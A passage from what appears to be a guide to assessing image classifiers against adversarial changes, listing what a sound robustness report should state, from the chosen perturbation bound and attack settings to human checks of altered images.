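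This flexibility lets an assessor choose a bound that fits the application, but a supplier could also choose one because it gives a better score. The written justification for the bound is therefore as important as the score.

### What a sound report should state

- The application, who might alter the images and how, and what any change must leave intact.
- The source and number of test images, how the tester chose them, and whether the score includes images that the model misclassified before the attack.
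- Accuracy on unaltered images, and the margin of error for every score.
- The distance, the scale of the pixel values, the image dimensions, and whether the limit applies before or after resizing and normalisation.
- The reason for the chosen bound, with results at several smaller and larger bounds and at the customary one.
- For attacks, their names, settings and number of steps, what they knew about the model, and how the tester adapted them to the defence. The report should include the result at 255/255.
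- For certificates, the share of images with a proof, the share with a known successful attack and the share still undecided.
- The largest change found by a separate check of the saved images.
- For random noise, its distribution and the evidence that it resembles noise in the application.
- How many people checked the altered images, under what conditions, and how often the correct label had changed. They should check images on which the model kept its answer as well as those on which it failed.
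- Plausible changes that the test didn't cover, such as stickers, shifts or fog.
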